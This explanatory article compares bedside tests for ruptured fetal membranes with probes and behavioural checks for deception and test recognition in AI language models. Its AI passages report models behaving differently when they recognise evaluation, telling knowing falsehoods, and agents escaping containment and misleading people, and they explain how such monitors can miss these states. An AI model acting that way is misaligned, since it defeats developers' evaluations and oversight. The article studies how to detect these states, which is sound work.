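# Confirming a hidden state with several cheap, imperfect tests: amniotic fluid and the internals of AI models

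## The two problems and the measures used to judge a test

A pregnant woman reports that fluid is leaking from her vagina. If it is amniotic fluid, the membranes around the fetus have broken, but if it is urine, semen or ordinary discharge, they may be intact. The doctor or midwife who examines her usually cannot see the break, so they look for fluid pooling in the vagina, test its acidity with a paper strip (nitrazine), and check a dried smear under a microscope for a fern-like pattern of crystals. These three *bedside tests* are cheap and quick, but other fluids can make each of them give a wrong result.

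Developers of AI language models, programs that have learned from large amounts of text to produce text, face a similar problem. They want to know whether a model is deceiving the people it talks to, or has recognised that a conversation is a test. They can read what the model writes and record the numbers it computes to produce that text, but neither shows the answer directly.

Broken membranes and a model's intent to deceive are both *hidden states*, facts that someone needs to confirm but cannot observe. In both fields, people run several imperfect tests and check whether the results agree. How strongly that agreement supports a conclusion depends on the details of each problem and on a few measures from medical statistics.

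### Amniotic fluid and the cost of a wrong diagnosis

The fetal membranes have two layers, the inner amnion and the chorion, which connects the amnion to the wall of the uterus. *Spontaneous preterm birth* describes them as a protective barrier and a watertight seal around the fetus and its fluid. The fluid cushions the fetus and umbilical cord, helps keep out infection, and gives the lungs, gut and muscles room to develop. According to StatPearls, an online medical reference, most of the fluid in the second and third trimesters is fetal urine, and secretions from the fetal lungs make up as much as a third. It is clear and about 98% water and electrolytes, so a wet pad can look much the same whether the fluid came from the uterus or the bladder.

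Membranes typically rupture around the onset of labour, as *Birth mode is associated with layer-specific mechanical changes in fetal membranes* notes, and no test is needed to explain that. The difficulty arises when they rupture before labour, which doctors call prelabour rupture, or preterm prelabour rupture if it happens before 37 weeks. Prelabour rupture occurs at term in about 8% of pregnancies and preterm in about 2–3%, according to *Prelabor Rupture of Membranes* (2020), a practice bulletin from the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG).

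At term, labour generally starts soon after the membranes rupture. The main danger is infection, and the mother's risk rises the longer the membranes have been open. Newborn infection rates can be up to seven times higher after prelabour rupture, according to *Maternal infection in the context of actively managed prelabor rupture of membranes*. Preterm rupture is rarer and more serious. At least half of these patients give birth within a week, regardless of treatment. ACOG reports clinically evident infection inside the uterus in 15–35% of cases, and early separation of the placenta (abruption) in 2–5%. The largest risks to the baby come from being born too soon, most commonly trouble with breathing. Nwankwo, Ugadu and colleagues (2026), in *Premature Rupture of Fetal Membranes*, attribute nearly a third of all preterm births to preterm rupture.

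The diagnosis also decides the treatment, which varies with the stage of pregnancy. At 37 weeks or later, ACOG recommends inducing labour if it does not begin by itself, although a short wait is acceptable. Before 34 weeks, as long as there is no infection or other complication, it recommends waiting and giving antibiotics to prolong the pregnancy and a course of corticosteroids to prepare the baby for an early birth. Between 34 and 37 weeks, doctors may either induce labour or wait.

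A wrong answer in either direction therefore does harm. Ng, Lim and colleagues (2013) point out in *Comparison between Amnisure Placental Alpha Microglobulin-1 Rapid Immunoassay and Standard Diagnostic Methods* that a woman wrongly diagnosed with a rupture may go through a hospital stay, antibiotics, steroids and an induced labour for nothing. Early in pregnancy the consequence can be worse. *Laboratory Tests for the Diagnosis of Rupture of Membranes* (2026) warns of iatrogenic preterm birth, an early delivery brought about by the doctors themselves.

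If a doctor misses a real rupture, the woman may go home untreated, with an open route for infection. In August 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued an alert about *protein tests*, commercial strips that detect proteins concentrated in amniotic fluid. The FDA (2018) had received reports of 13 fetal deaths, and of health complications in pregnant women, related to the use of these strips. Such reports do not establish that a false result caused each death. The agency worried that clinicians were relying on the strip alone, although its label tells them to combine it with other assessments, and would therefore not catch a false negative.

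Most cases are easier to diagnose. About 90% of women with prelabour rupture describe a sudden gush followed by steady leaking, and an examination usually confirms the rupture. Nwankwo and colleagues estimate that 10–20% of cases remain in doubt, while *Laboratory Tests for the Diagnosis of Rupture of Membranes* puts the figure at up to 10%. The estimates probably differ because the higher one counts cases still uncertain after the history and physical examination, while the lower one counts those still uncertain after the nitrazine and fern tests as well.

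### Deception and test recognition in a language model

Before a company releases a language model, it tests what the model can do and whether it behaves safely. This testing assumes that behaviour during a test is informative about behaviour in ordinary use (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, 2026). The assumption fails if the model infers from the prompt that it is being tested and changes its answers as a result. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that some models can now tell tests from ordinary use and behave differently in each, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Heidari and colleagues describe one case in which an outside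 evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) because the model remarked so often that it was being evaluated.

Deception is harder to define, since the word normally implies an intention, and philosophers disagree about whether models have intentions. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) avoid much of this dispute by looking only for *knowing falsehoods*, which are statements that the model believes to be false. A true statement can count if the model believes it is false, but not if it is merely misleading.

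Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence for what a model believes. The conversation may contain clear evidence of a fact, such as a search result that the model then contradicts. The model may give one answer under pressure and a different one once the experimenter removes the pressure. Or its training may have required it to learn the fact. A reader can catch the lie from the transcript only in the first case. Suppose two models deny having a secret goal, but only one acquired such a goal in training. Their denials can match word for word, even though only the model with the goal is lying.

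The two kinds of test available are probes and behavioural checks. A *probe* is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained on labelled examples to predict a property from a neural network's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. A *behavioural check* infers the hidden state from what the model says or does in a set situation, for instance by asking it afterwards whether it thought the conversation was a test, or by searching its written reasoning for remarks that it did.

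Each of these has a weakness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) observes that asking the model changes the input, so its answer does not reveal what it had recognised before anyone asked. Written reasoning gives only a lower limit on how often the model recognises a test, because a model that doesn't mention a test may have failed to notice it or may have noticed without writing it down. A probe reads the model's internal state without asking anything, but it may have learned to detect something that merely accompanied the property in its training examples, such as the layout of a quiz.

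Errors do harm here too. A developer who misses deception, or misses that a model behaved well only because it recognised a test, may release the model based on results that mean very little. Hollinsworth and colleagues point to recent incidents in which AI agents (models that use software tools with little supervision) escaped the environments built to contain them, hacked companies and governments, and tried to mislead people. A false alarm can lead a developer to throw out sound test results or halt an honest agent mid-task, and staff who see enough false alarms will begin to ignore the true ones.

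An obstetrician often learns more by waiting, because a woman with broken membranes tends to keep leaking and the evidence accumulates before she gives birth. With an AI model, there is no comparable moment when the truth becomes clear. This difference affects how well anyone can measure the tests, because a test's accuracy can only be judged against a *reference standard*, the best available determination of the truth.

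### Sensitivity, specificity and the base rate

In an invented example, 1,000 women who report leaking fluid all take the same test. The reference standard shows that 200 of them have broken membranes.

| | Membranes broken | Membranes intact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 180 | 160 | 340 |
| Test negative | 20 | 640 | 660 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of cases with the hidden state that the test marks positive, here 180 out of 200, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of cases without the state that the test marks negative, here 640 out of 800, or 80%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of cases without the state that the test marks positive, here the other 160 of the 800 women with intact membranes, or 20%. The *base rate* is the share of all cases that have the state, here 200 out of 1,000, or 20%.

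A woman with a positive result wants to know how likely it is that her membranes have broken, and none of these figures is that probability. The top row of the table shows that 180 of the 340 women with a positive result have a rupture, which is 53%. It is easy to misread a sensitivity of 90% as a 90% chance of rupture. Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, explains this mistake as confusing how often people with a condition test positive with how often people who test positive have the condition.

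The gap between the two answers depends heavily on the base rate. Habibzadeh illustrates this with a blood test for prostate cancer that has a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 93%. If 80% of 80-year-old men have the cancer, a positive result in a man of that age means a 97% chance that he has it. If only 0.5% of 25-year-old men have it, the same result at that age means a chance of less than 5%. The test is equally good in both men, but so many 25-year-olds are healthy that even a small false-positive rate produces more false alarms than there are cancers.

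In theory, a test's sensitivity and specificity do not change with the base rate, but their published values depend on whom researchers studied and which reference standard they used, so treating them as fixed properties of the test requires caution. A test will look better when a study compares women who have had an obvious gush of fluid with women who have no symptoms than it does among the doubtful cases, where doctors need it.

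### From odds before a test to odds after it

The *likelihood ratio* combines sensitivity and specificity in one number. It states how many times more often a result occurs when the hidden state is present than when it is absent. StatPearls' *Diagnostic Testing Accuracy* gives the two formulas:

- for a positive result, sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), here 0.90 ÷ 0.20 = 4.5
- for a negative result, (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity, here 0.10 ÷ 0.80 = 0.125

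A ratio of 1 means the result carries no information. The further the ratio is from 1, in either direction, the more the result should change someone's mind.

To use the ratio, it is easiest to work in odds, which are the probability that something is the case divided by the probability that it is not. A base rate of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 0.25. The rule for updating, a form of Bayes' theorem, is then a single multiplication:

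odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

After a positive result, the odds are 0.25 × 4.5 = 1.125. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability, which is 1.125 ÷ 2.125, or 53%, as in the table. After a negative result, the odds are 0.25 × 0.125, or about 0.03, which is a probability of 3%.

With the same test, the probability after a positive result depends heavily on the probability before it. If half of the women had broken membranes, a positive result would raise the probability from 50% to 82%. If only 2% did, the probability would rise to about 8%. A developer who screens a model's everyday conversations for lies may well be closer to the 2% case, where most alarms would be false even with a fairly good detector.

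Many tests, including probes, produce a score rather than a yes or no, so someone has to choose the cut-off above which a score counts as positive. Raising the cut-off gives fewer false positives but more missed cases. The best cut-off depends on how much worse one error is than the other. Missing a rupture is serious enough to justify accepting some false alarms. To compare detectors without choosing a cut-off, researchers often report the *AUROC*, the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible cut-off. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen case with the hidden state scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it. A coin toss has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect test has 1.0. The AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off or a base rate, so a developer cannot tell from a high AUROC alone what share of the alarms will be real.

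### What a second positive result adds

A test with a likelihood ratio of 4.5 is weak on its own, since a positive result leaves the woman in the example with roughly even odds. Doing more tests seems to solve this. If a second test has the same ratio and is also positive, multiplying by 4.5 again raises the odds from 1.125 to about 5, a probability of 84%. A third such result raises them to almost 23, or 96%.

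That arithmetic assumes that each additional test provides new information. Suppose the second and third tests respond to the same features of the fluid as the first, so that every woman who is positive on one is positive on all three. The 160 women with intact membranes then get three false positives each, and the probability of rupture after three positive results is still 53%. The clinician sees the same three results in both situations. A developer can be in the same position if the quiz-like layout of a prompt both triggers a probe and leads the model, when asked, to call the conversation a test. So when does agreement among several weak tests justify confidence, rather than reflect a shared error?

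## Taking the sample and reading each bedside test

Whether three positive results count as three separate pieces of evidence depends on what each test responds to. Each bedside test detects a property of amniotic fluid, rather than the fluid itself or a break in the membranes. Pooling shows liquid in the vagina, nitrazine shows that the liquid is not very acidic, and the fern test shows that it leaves branching crystals when it dries. Amniotic fluid has all three properties, but urine, blood, semen and mucus can each have some of them.

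### Examining the woman and looking for fluid

The clinician first asks when the leaking began, how much fluid there was and what colour it was. The clinician then inserts a sterile speculum, which holds the walls of the vagina apart, to see whether the cervix, the neck of the uterus, has begun to open and whether the umbilical cord has slipped through it. ACOG advises against feeling the cervix with the fingers unless the woman seems to be in active labour or about to give birth, because this raises the risk of infection and adds little to what the speculum shows.

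The examiner looks for fluid passing out of the cervix and for a pool in the posterior fornix, the recess behind the cervix where liquid collects when a woman lies on her back. Fluid coming from the cervix is the more direct evidence, since urine reaches the vagina only from outside.

If no fluid is visible, the clinician can ask the woman to cough or bear down, which may push some out. When there is no urgency, she can rest half-sitting for 30 minutes before the examination so that fluid can collect, as Shazly, Ahmed and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Middle-East OBGYN Graduate Education (MOGGE) Foundation Practice Guidelines*. She can also wear a sterile pad for 30 minutes to an hour, after which the pad's colour and smell may help to distinguish amniotic fluid from urine, the most common alternative.

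In *Preterm labour and birth* (2015), England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises clinicians who see pooled amniotic fluid to do no further tests and to treat the woman as having ruptured membranes. The guideline committee based this advice on clinical judgement, calling pooling an obvious sign, and did not review studies of its accuracy. Other liquids also collect in the same place. Gorodeski, Haimovitz and Bahari (1982), in *Reevaluation of the pH, ferning and nile blue sulphate staining methods*, name cervical mucus as the main contaminant in the upper vagina and also list urine, bath water and vaginal discharge.

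Not seeing a pool is much weaker evidence. Looking for leakage with a speculum misses 12–30% of ruptures, according to *Vaginal Fluid Urea and Creatinine in the Diagnosis of Premature Rupture of Membranes*. The break may be small, or most of the fluid may have drained away before the woman arrived.

For the other two tests, the clinician takes a sample from the pool or the posterior fornix, usually with a sterile swab. It is best to keep the swab away from the cervix, where it would pick up mucus. Disinfectants and lubricants that the clinician has already used in the vagina can also affect the results. For this reason, the study *The accuracy of placental alpha-microglobuline-1 test* examined women without disinfectant and kept lubricants and antiseptics away from the fern smear.

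Shazly and colleagues point out that the strip and the smear both need some pooled fluid to work properly. A woman with too little fluid to form a pool may well have too little for the other two tests, so all three can come back negative.

### Nitrazine and the acidity of the fluid

Vaginal secretions normally have a pH of about 3.8–4.5, and amniotic fluid about 7.1–7.3. Each pH unit is a tenfold difference in acidity, so normal secretions are roughly 400 to 3,000 times as acidic as amniotic fluid. The clinician wets a strip of paper containing the dye nitrazine with the sample. The strip stays yellow if the fluid is acidic and turns blue if its pH is above about 6.0.

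A blue strip therefore means that something has made the fluid less acidic, and amniotic fluid is only one possible cause. Blood and semen are slightly alkaline, and alkaline antiseptics and certain lubricants also raise the pH. So do two common infections: bacterial vaginosis, in which other bacteria displace the ones that keep the vagina acidic, and trichomoniasis, which is caused by a parasite. Urine is usually acidic, but alkaline urine can also turn the strip blue. The colour is the same in every case, so a clinician cannot tell from the strip which cause is responsible.

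How often this happens depends on whom researchers test. *The Ferning and Nitrazine Tests of Amniotic Fluid Between 12 and 41 Weeks Gestation* (Bennett, Cullen and colleagues, 1993) reports that earlier studies found accuracies of 87–97% for nitrazine, but most of those studies used samples of pooled fluid from women who had plenty of it. The one study that NICE accepted as evidence tested 98 women who had symptoms before 37 weeks. It found a sensitivity of 85% but a specificity of only 39.7%, which means that six in ten women with intact membranes had a positive strip.

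The likelihood ratio for a positive result in that study was 1.40, close to the uninformative value of 1. In a group where 20% of women have a rupture, a blue strip would raise the probability to just 26%. A negative result was more useful, with a ratio of 0.37, and would lower the probability to about 8%. This difference is expected because many other fluids can turn the strip blue, but it is unlikely to stay yellow when there is a lot of amniotic fluid.

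NICE therefore recommends against using nitrazine to diagnose preterm rupture. Its committee worried that a false positive could lead to unnecessary treatment, including antibiotics, because it knew of randomised trials in which children had a higher risk of cerebral palsy if their mothers had received antibiotics during preterm labour with intact membranes. NICE's *Update information*, a log of changes that runs to February 2026, lists no revision to the recommendation.

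NICE rated the evidence behind its recommendation as very low quality. But the plausible range for the test's positive likelihood ratio was 1.10 to 1.80, and even 1.80 is poor. A more important limit is that NICE deliberately excluded studies of women at term, and its advice does not cover them. ACOG, whose guidance covers women both before and at term, still lists a pH test among the usual ways to confirm a rupture.

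Other comparisons favour the fern test over nitrazine on false positives. *Diagnosis of preterm rupture of membranes* (1990) compared the two in preterm patients and found similar sensitivity, but significantly better specificity for ferning. Shazly and colleagues, who write for hospitals with few resources, recommend the microscope over the strip because nitrazine gives false positives and requires a steady supply of strips. However, 575 of the 597 Middle Eastern obstetricians they surveyed said they did not use the fern test.

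A stricter cut-off may reduce false positives. Gorodeski and colleagues used general pH paper instead of nitrazine and counted a result as positive only if the pH was above 7.0. Among 60 women with intact membranes, 11% had a false positive on a single sample. That is far lower than in the study NICE used, but the two groups of women differed in other ways, so the cut-off may not explain the whole difference. A stricter cut-off may also miss some ruptures, because pure amniotic fluid is only slightly above 7.0 and a little acidic discharge mixed into it may bring the pH below the cut-off.

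### Ferning and the crystals in a dried smear

To do the fern test, the clinician spreads the fluid thinly on a clean glass slide, lets it air-dry, and examines it under a microscope at low power. SUNY Downstate, a university hospital in New York, attributes the fern-like pattern to the relative concentrations of sodium chloride, proteins and carbohydrates in the fluid, of which the salt is the most essential. As the water evaporates, the salt crystallizes, and the protein around it disturbs the crystals' growth, so they form branches instead of the separate cubes that salt forms on its own.

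Many body fluids contain both salt and protein, so ferning is not unique to amniotic fluid. George Papanicolaou, who invented the Pap smear, first described it in the 1940s in cervical mucus, the substance most likely to cause a false positive. Mucus was therefore already well known to fern when obstetricians began using the test to look for ruptured membranes about a decade later.

Drying time affects whether amniotic fluid shows ferning. Bennett and colleagues took fluid directly from the uterus with a needle (amniocentesis), so they knew every sample was amniotic fluid. When they let 112 samples dry for only three minutes, 86.6% showed ferning. Drying them over a flame raised this to 96.4%. All 363 samples in a second set, left to dry completely for up to ten minutes, showed ferning. Every sample in both sets was positive on nitrazine, and the researchers concluded that both tests work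 from 12 to 41 weeks of pregnancy.

Given that result, the stage of a woman's pregnancy is not a good explanation for a smear without ferns, but reading the slide too soon might be. The result does not establish that the test detects all ruptures, because a vaginal swab rarely picks up pure amniotic fluid.

Cervical mucus is the best-known substance besides amniotic fluid that can leave a fern-like pattern, but semen, urine and some antiseptic solutions can too. Semen can therefore produce a false positive on both the nitrazine and fern tests. *The fingerprint, a false-positive fern test* (Lodeiro, Hsieh and colleagues, 1989) describes a woman 32 weeks pregnant with a possible rupture, whose slides showed an unusual ferning pattern although no amniotic fluid was visible in her vagina. Her doctors reproduced the pattern by pressing a finger on clean glass. Skin leaves traces of salt and organic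 material, which are probably enough to produce the pattern.

The fern test has one advantage over the paper strip because the shape of the crystals can indicate their source. *Arborization Test of Amniotic Fluid* (Gupta and Gupta, 1977) describes the pattern from cervical mucus as heavy, dark and wide, and the one from amniotic fluid as thin and delicate. *Ferning in amniotic fluid* (Gaddey, Bailey and Smith, 2011) reports that antiseptics, semen, fingerprints and mucus don't produce the fine branching of uncontaminated amniotic fluid. Anyone who sees coarse or patchy ferns on the slide should suspect a contaminant and take a fresh sample.

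It would be unwise to rely on this distinction too heavily, because the descriptions come from clear examples and a real smear may contain a mixture of fluids. Hospitals can also do little to check how well their staff make the distinction. McLaren Health Care's *Ferning Test*, a written procedure for hospital staff, notes that nobody sells prepared control samples for the test and offers reference pictures instead.

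### What can hide a real rupture

The simplest cause of a false negative is a lack of fluid. A small leak may never produce enough to sample, and after a large one the fluid may drain away. Gorodeski and colleagues measured how quickly the tests become less reliable after a rupture. They tested women whose membranes had definitely ruptured and who were not in active labour, and grouped the results by time since rupture. The table gives the share of ruptures that each test missed on a single sample.

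| Time since rupture | Missed by pH paper | Missed by fern test |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 hour | 9.5% | 20% |
| 2–4 hours | 12% | 12% |
| 5–12 hours | 12% | 45% |
| 13–24 hours | 36% | 54% |
| More than 24 hours | 50% | 50% |

The last row comes from only ten women, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the trend is clear. After a day, both tests missed about half of the ruptures. *Diagnosis of preterm rupture of membranes* also found that accuracy fell after 24 hours. The two tests differed more between 5 and 12 hours after the rupture, when the fern test already missed nearly half of the cases and the pH paper missed one in eight.

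A woman with a slow trickle of fluid may wait a day to see if it stops, and by then a negative result from either test is poor evidence that her membranes are intact. Women with a sudden gush tend to go to hospital quickly, but they need the tests less because their diagnosis is rarely in doubt.

Blood causes a different problem because it can make the ferns disappear. Gaddey and colleagues reviewed laboratory experiments that mixed amniotic fluid with measured amounts of blood, and reported that blood had no effect on ferning until it made up more than 10% of the sample. This agrees with a 1962 study by Smith and Callagan, cited by Gupta and Gupta, in which the pattern vanished once there was less than ten times as much amniotic fluid as blood. A pink tinge is therefore no reason to distrust a positive fern test, but a negative result from a heavily bloody sample is unreliable.

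Some hospital instructions, such as *Fern Test Training*, instead list blood as a cause of false positives on the fern test. The mixing experiments give stronger support for false negatives, because known amniotic fluid lost its fern pattern when mixed with blood. Blood could cause both errors, since it contains its own salt and protein, and the experiments did not rule out that it sometimes leaves a misleading pattern when no amniotic fluid is present.

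Sources also disagree about meconium, the baby's first stool, which sometimes stains the fluid green or brown. Gaddey and colleagues report that it left the fern pattern unchanged at every dilution, while Gupta and Gupta say it can obscure the crystals. The disagreement hardly matters, because meconium comes from the fetus, so finding it in the vagina is itself evidence that the membranes have broken. Under the McLaren procedure, staff should skip the fern test when the fluid contains meconium.

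The last cause is avoidable. A slide that has not dried completely may show no ferns, or too few to notice, and a reader who checks only one part of the slide can miss them. SUNY Downstate's instructions are to use no heat or cover glass, and to search the whole slide if ferns are hard to find.

### Which confounders affect which tests

The table below summarizes these *confounders*, things other than a rupture that can make a test positive, and the conditions that can hide a real rupture. A dash means that the guidelines and studies above describe no effect for that combination, though there may still be one.

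| Confounder or condition | Pooling | Nitrazine | Fern test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urine | False positive | False positive if alkaline | False positive |
| Semen | Possible false positive | False positive | False positive, with an atypical pattern |
| Blood | – | False positive | False negative above about 10% blood; some hospitals also list false positives |
| Cervical mucus | False positive | – | False positive, with coarse branching |
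| Bacterial vaginosis or trichomonas | False positive if there is heavy discharge | False positive | False negative if there is heavy discharge |
| Alkaline antiseptics | – | False positive | False positive with some solutions |
| Certain lubricants | – | False positive | Effect unclear, best avoided |
| Bath water | False positive | – | – |
| Fingerprint on the slide | – | – | False positive |
| Slide not fully dry | – | – | False negative |
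| Little fluid, or a long delay | False negative | False negative | False negative |

A few rows need care. The effect of discharge on the fern test is uncertain. Shazly and colleagues warn that heavy contamination can hide the crystals, but mixing in vaginal discharge made no difference in the experiments that Gaddey and colleagues reviewed. ACOG lists the substances that cause false positives together, without saying which test each one affects. Most of them are easiest to explain through their effect on pH.

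### Accuracy in the women who need the test

The fern test's accuracy varies greatly with the patients tested. Gaddey and colleagues cite a review of 11 studies, covering 2,804 women in labour who had reported losing fluid, in which the test had an average sensitivity of 96% and specificity of 96.2%.

Gupta and Gupta's study, from a hospital in Ajmer, India, gives a very different impression. They found ferns in every smear from 50 women with known ruptures and in none from 50 women with intact membranes. Then they tested 100 women who had come in reporting a leak. Of the 80 who turned out to have a rupture, 74 (92.5%) had ferns. But so did 12 of the 20 whose membranes were intact, a false-positive rate of 60%.

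The paper's summary gives 6 false positives, but its table and text give 12, and only 12 is consistent with the total of 86 positive smears. With 12, the likelihood ratio for a positive result is 0.925 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.5, hardly better than that of nitrazine. Gupta and Gupta took their samples well away from the cervix and did not think mucus had caused the false positives, so these remain unexplained. Twenty women is a small group, and three of the earlier studies they list found ferns in fewer than 5% of women with intact membranes, while another found them in 87.5%.

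The most informative comparison is *Value of the fern test to confirm or reject the diagnosis of ruptured membranes* (de Haan, Offermans and colleagues, 1994). It reports fern tests on 51 women at term who were in labour with ruptured membranes, and on a second group who were not in labour and had a vague loss of fluid. The slide readers had no clinical information about the women. The figures below for the second group come from Gaddey and colleagues, and the original abstract gives almost identical values of 51.4% and 70.8%.

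| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio, positive | Likelihood ratio, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In labour | 98.0% | 88.2% | 8.3 | 0.02 |
| Not in labour | 51.3% | 70.5% | 1.7 | 0.69 |

In labour, a positive smear multiplies the odds of a rupture by about eight, and a negative one nearly rules it out. Neither result changes the odds much outside labour, which is mainly when anyone needs the answer. A woman in established labour will give birth soon whatever the smear shows.

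De Haan and colleagues offer two reasons why their results differ from earlier ones. First, their patients were not in labour and had only a vague loss of fluid, so they likely had less amniotic fluid to sample. Second, the people reading the smears did not know the women's histories. Someone who has just heard about a soaked bed may be more inclined to see ferns in an ambiguous smear, and in a study that allows this, some of the accuracy attributed to the microscope will come from what the patient said.

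The likelihood ratio of 1.7 may be slightly too low. De Haan and colleagues report that the test was right in 63% of the women who were not in labour and wrong in 29%, which leaves 8% unaccounted for. The published numbers fit together exactly if there were 100 women, 39 of them with a rupture, and eight had smears that were neither clearly positive nor clearly negative. The usual formula counts those eight as errors. If only clearly positive smears count as positive, the test was positive in 20 of the 39 women with a rupture and 13 of the 61 without one, for a ratio of about 2.4, which is still weak evidence.

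Before the test, a woman in the second group had a 39% chance of having a rupture. Based on the published ratios, a positive fern test would raise that chance to 53%, and a negative one would lower it to 31%. If a doctor sent home the women in this group who tested negative, nearly a third of them would have ruptured membranes.

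## Combining the results into one verdict

After the examination, a clinician usually has several results: whether there is a pool of fluid, whether the strip is blue or yellow, and whether the smear shows ferns. These results often conflict, so the clinician needs a rule for combining them into one decision. The choice of rule affects how many ruptures the clinician misses and how many women receive unnecessary treatment.

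The conventional rule, which Ng and colleagues used as their standard method, is to diagnose a rupture if at least two of the three bedside tests are positive. A stricter rule requires every test to be positive, and a looser one accepts any single positive. Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2024), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, note that the strict rule is also called "believe the negative", since one negative result overrides any number of positives. The loose rule is called "believe the positive".

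All of these rules simply count positive results. The alternative is to multiply the tests' likelihood ratios, which gives more weight to the better tests.

### What each rule gains and loses

If the tests are conditionally independent, you can calculate how well a combination will perform from the sensitivity and specificity of each test. *Conditional independence* means that, among cases with the same true state, one test's result gives no information about another's. For example, among women with ruptured membranes, ferns must be equally likely whether the strip is yellow or blue, and the same must be true among women with intact membranes.

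Across all women, the results of two useful tests will tend to agree, because a woman with a blue strip is more likely to have a rupture and therefore more likely to have ferns. Newman and Kohn (2018), in *Multiple tests and multivariable decision rules*, explain that this agreement is not a problem, because conditional independence only requires the results to be independent among women with a rupture and among women without one.

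If it does hold, the probabilities multiply. Böttcher and Felder's *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives these formulas, where Se₁ and Sp₁ are the sensitivity and specificity of test 1, and so on.

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| All three positive | Se₁ × Se₂ × Se₃ | 1 − (1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)(1 − Sp₃) |
| Any positive | 1 − (1 − Se₁)(1 − Se₂)(1 − Se₃) | Sp₁ × Sp₂ × Sp₃ |
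| At least two of three | Se₁Se₂ + Se₁Se₃ + Se₂Se₃ − 2Se₁Se₂Se₃ | Sp₁Sp₂ + Sp₁Sp₃ + Sp₂Sp₃ − 2Sp₁Sp₂Sp₃ |

The all-positive rule gives a positive result only if every test is positive, so its sensitivity is the product of the three sensitivities, and its false-positive rate is the product of the three false-positive rates. The any-positive rule gives a negative result only if every test is negative, so the miss rates and the specificities multiply instead. The two-of-three formula adds up the probabilities that each pair of tests is positive. This counts women who are positive on all three tests three times, so the last term subtracts two of those counts.

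The table shows the size of these effects by applying each rule to 1,000 women, 100 of whom have a rupture. The assumed rates for nitrazine (87% of ruptures detected, 17% false positives) and the fern test (90% and 6%) are close to published ones. The rates for pooling (80% and 10%) are invented.

| Rule | Ruptures missed (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrazine alone | 13 | 153 |
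| Fern test alone | 10 | 54 |
| Pooling alone | 20 | 90 |
| All three positive | 37 | 1 |
| Any positive | Fewer than 1 | 268 |
| At least two of three | 5 | 28 |

Requiring all three tests to be positive eliminates almost all false alarms but misses more than a third of the ruptures. Accepting any single positive catches nearly every rupture but gives more than two false alarms for each rupture it detects. With these rates, requiring at least two positives misses fewer ruptures and gives fewer false alarms than any one test alone.

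That advantage is not guaranteed. Among the 187 women with a rupture in the study by Ng and colleagues, pooling detected 86.6% of the ruptures, nitrazine 77.5% and the fern test 62.6%. Requiring at least two of the three tests to be positive detected 78.1%, fewer than pooling alone. The formula predicts about 86% for tests with these sensitivities. The result was probably lower because women with little fluid tended to be negative on several tests at once.

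Nor can the study settle how well the rule prevents false alarms. It recorded none, but only 24 of the women had intact membranes.

The best rule depends partly on the base rate. Böttcher and Felder point out that requiring every test to be positive is more attractive when the condition is rare, because most people tested don't have it and any positive result they get is false. When the condition is common, missed cases become the larger concern and the any-positive rule looks better. The harm from each kind of error matters too, so two clinics with the same tests and similar patients could reasonably choose different rules.

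### Testing in sequence

A clinician can stop testing a woman once the remaining tests can't change the verdict. Under the all-positive rule, that happens at the first negative result, and under the any-positive rule, at the first positive. With two of three, the clinician needs the third test only if the first two disagree.

Böttcher and colleagues show that stopping early in this way reduces the number of tests without changing sensitivity or specificity. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 women to test and requires both the nitrazine strip and the fern smear to be positive. If it starts with the strip, 240 women test positive (87 with a rupture and 153 without), and only they need a smear. The clinic does 1,240 tests instead of 2,000. If it starts with the smear, only 144 women need a strip, for a total of 1,144 tests.

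The order with the fewest tests can still take more time and work. A smear needs several minutes to dry and someone to read it under a microscope, while a strip gives its result almost immediately. Starting with the strip uses more strips but 760 fewer smears.

For suspected preterm rupture, NICE recommends a sequence that resembles the any-positive rule. A visible pool is enough for a diagnosis, and the clinician does a protein test only if there is no pool. A positive protein test is not enough on its own, so the clinician must also consider the woman's condition, her history and the stage of pregnancy, and may reassess her later instead of treating her immediately. If the protein test is negative, the woman does not receive preventive antibiotics, and the clinician tells her that a rupture is unlikely but to return if she has more symptoms.

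NICE also advises against testing for a rupture at all once labour is established.

### What happened when researchers combined the tests

In the best-known study of combined tests, *Diagnosis of ruptured fetal membranes* (1969), Friedman and McElin did six tests on vaginal fluid from 100 consecutive women in labour and compared the results with the condition of the membranes at delivery. They concluded that a clinician could reach about 93% accuracy with any three of four methods, namely a careful history, nitrazine, the fern test and a stain called Nile blue. The best time to take the sample was within two hours of the suspected rupture.

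Nile blue detects cells the fetus has shed into the amniotic fluid, rather than the fluid's acidity or salt. The clinician mixes a drop of vaginal fluid with the dye on a slide and looks at it under a microscope. Cells that contain neutral fat, as many fetal cells do late in pregnancy, turn yellow to orange, and other cells turn blue. Gorodeski and colleagues counted a slide as positive if any field of view contained a cluster of orange-brown cells or three such cells without nuclei.

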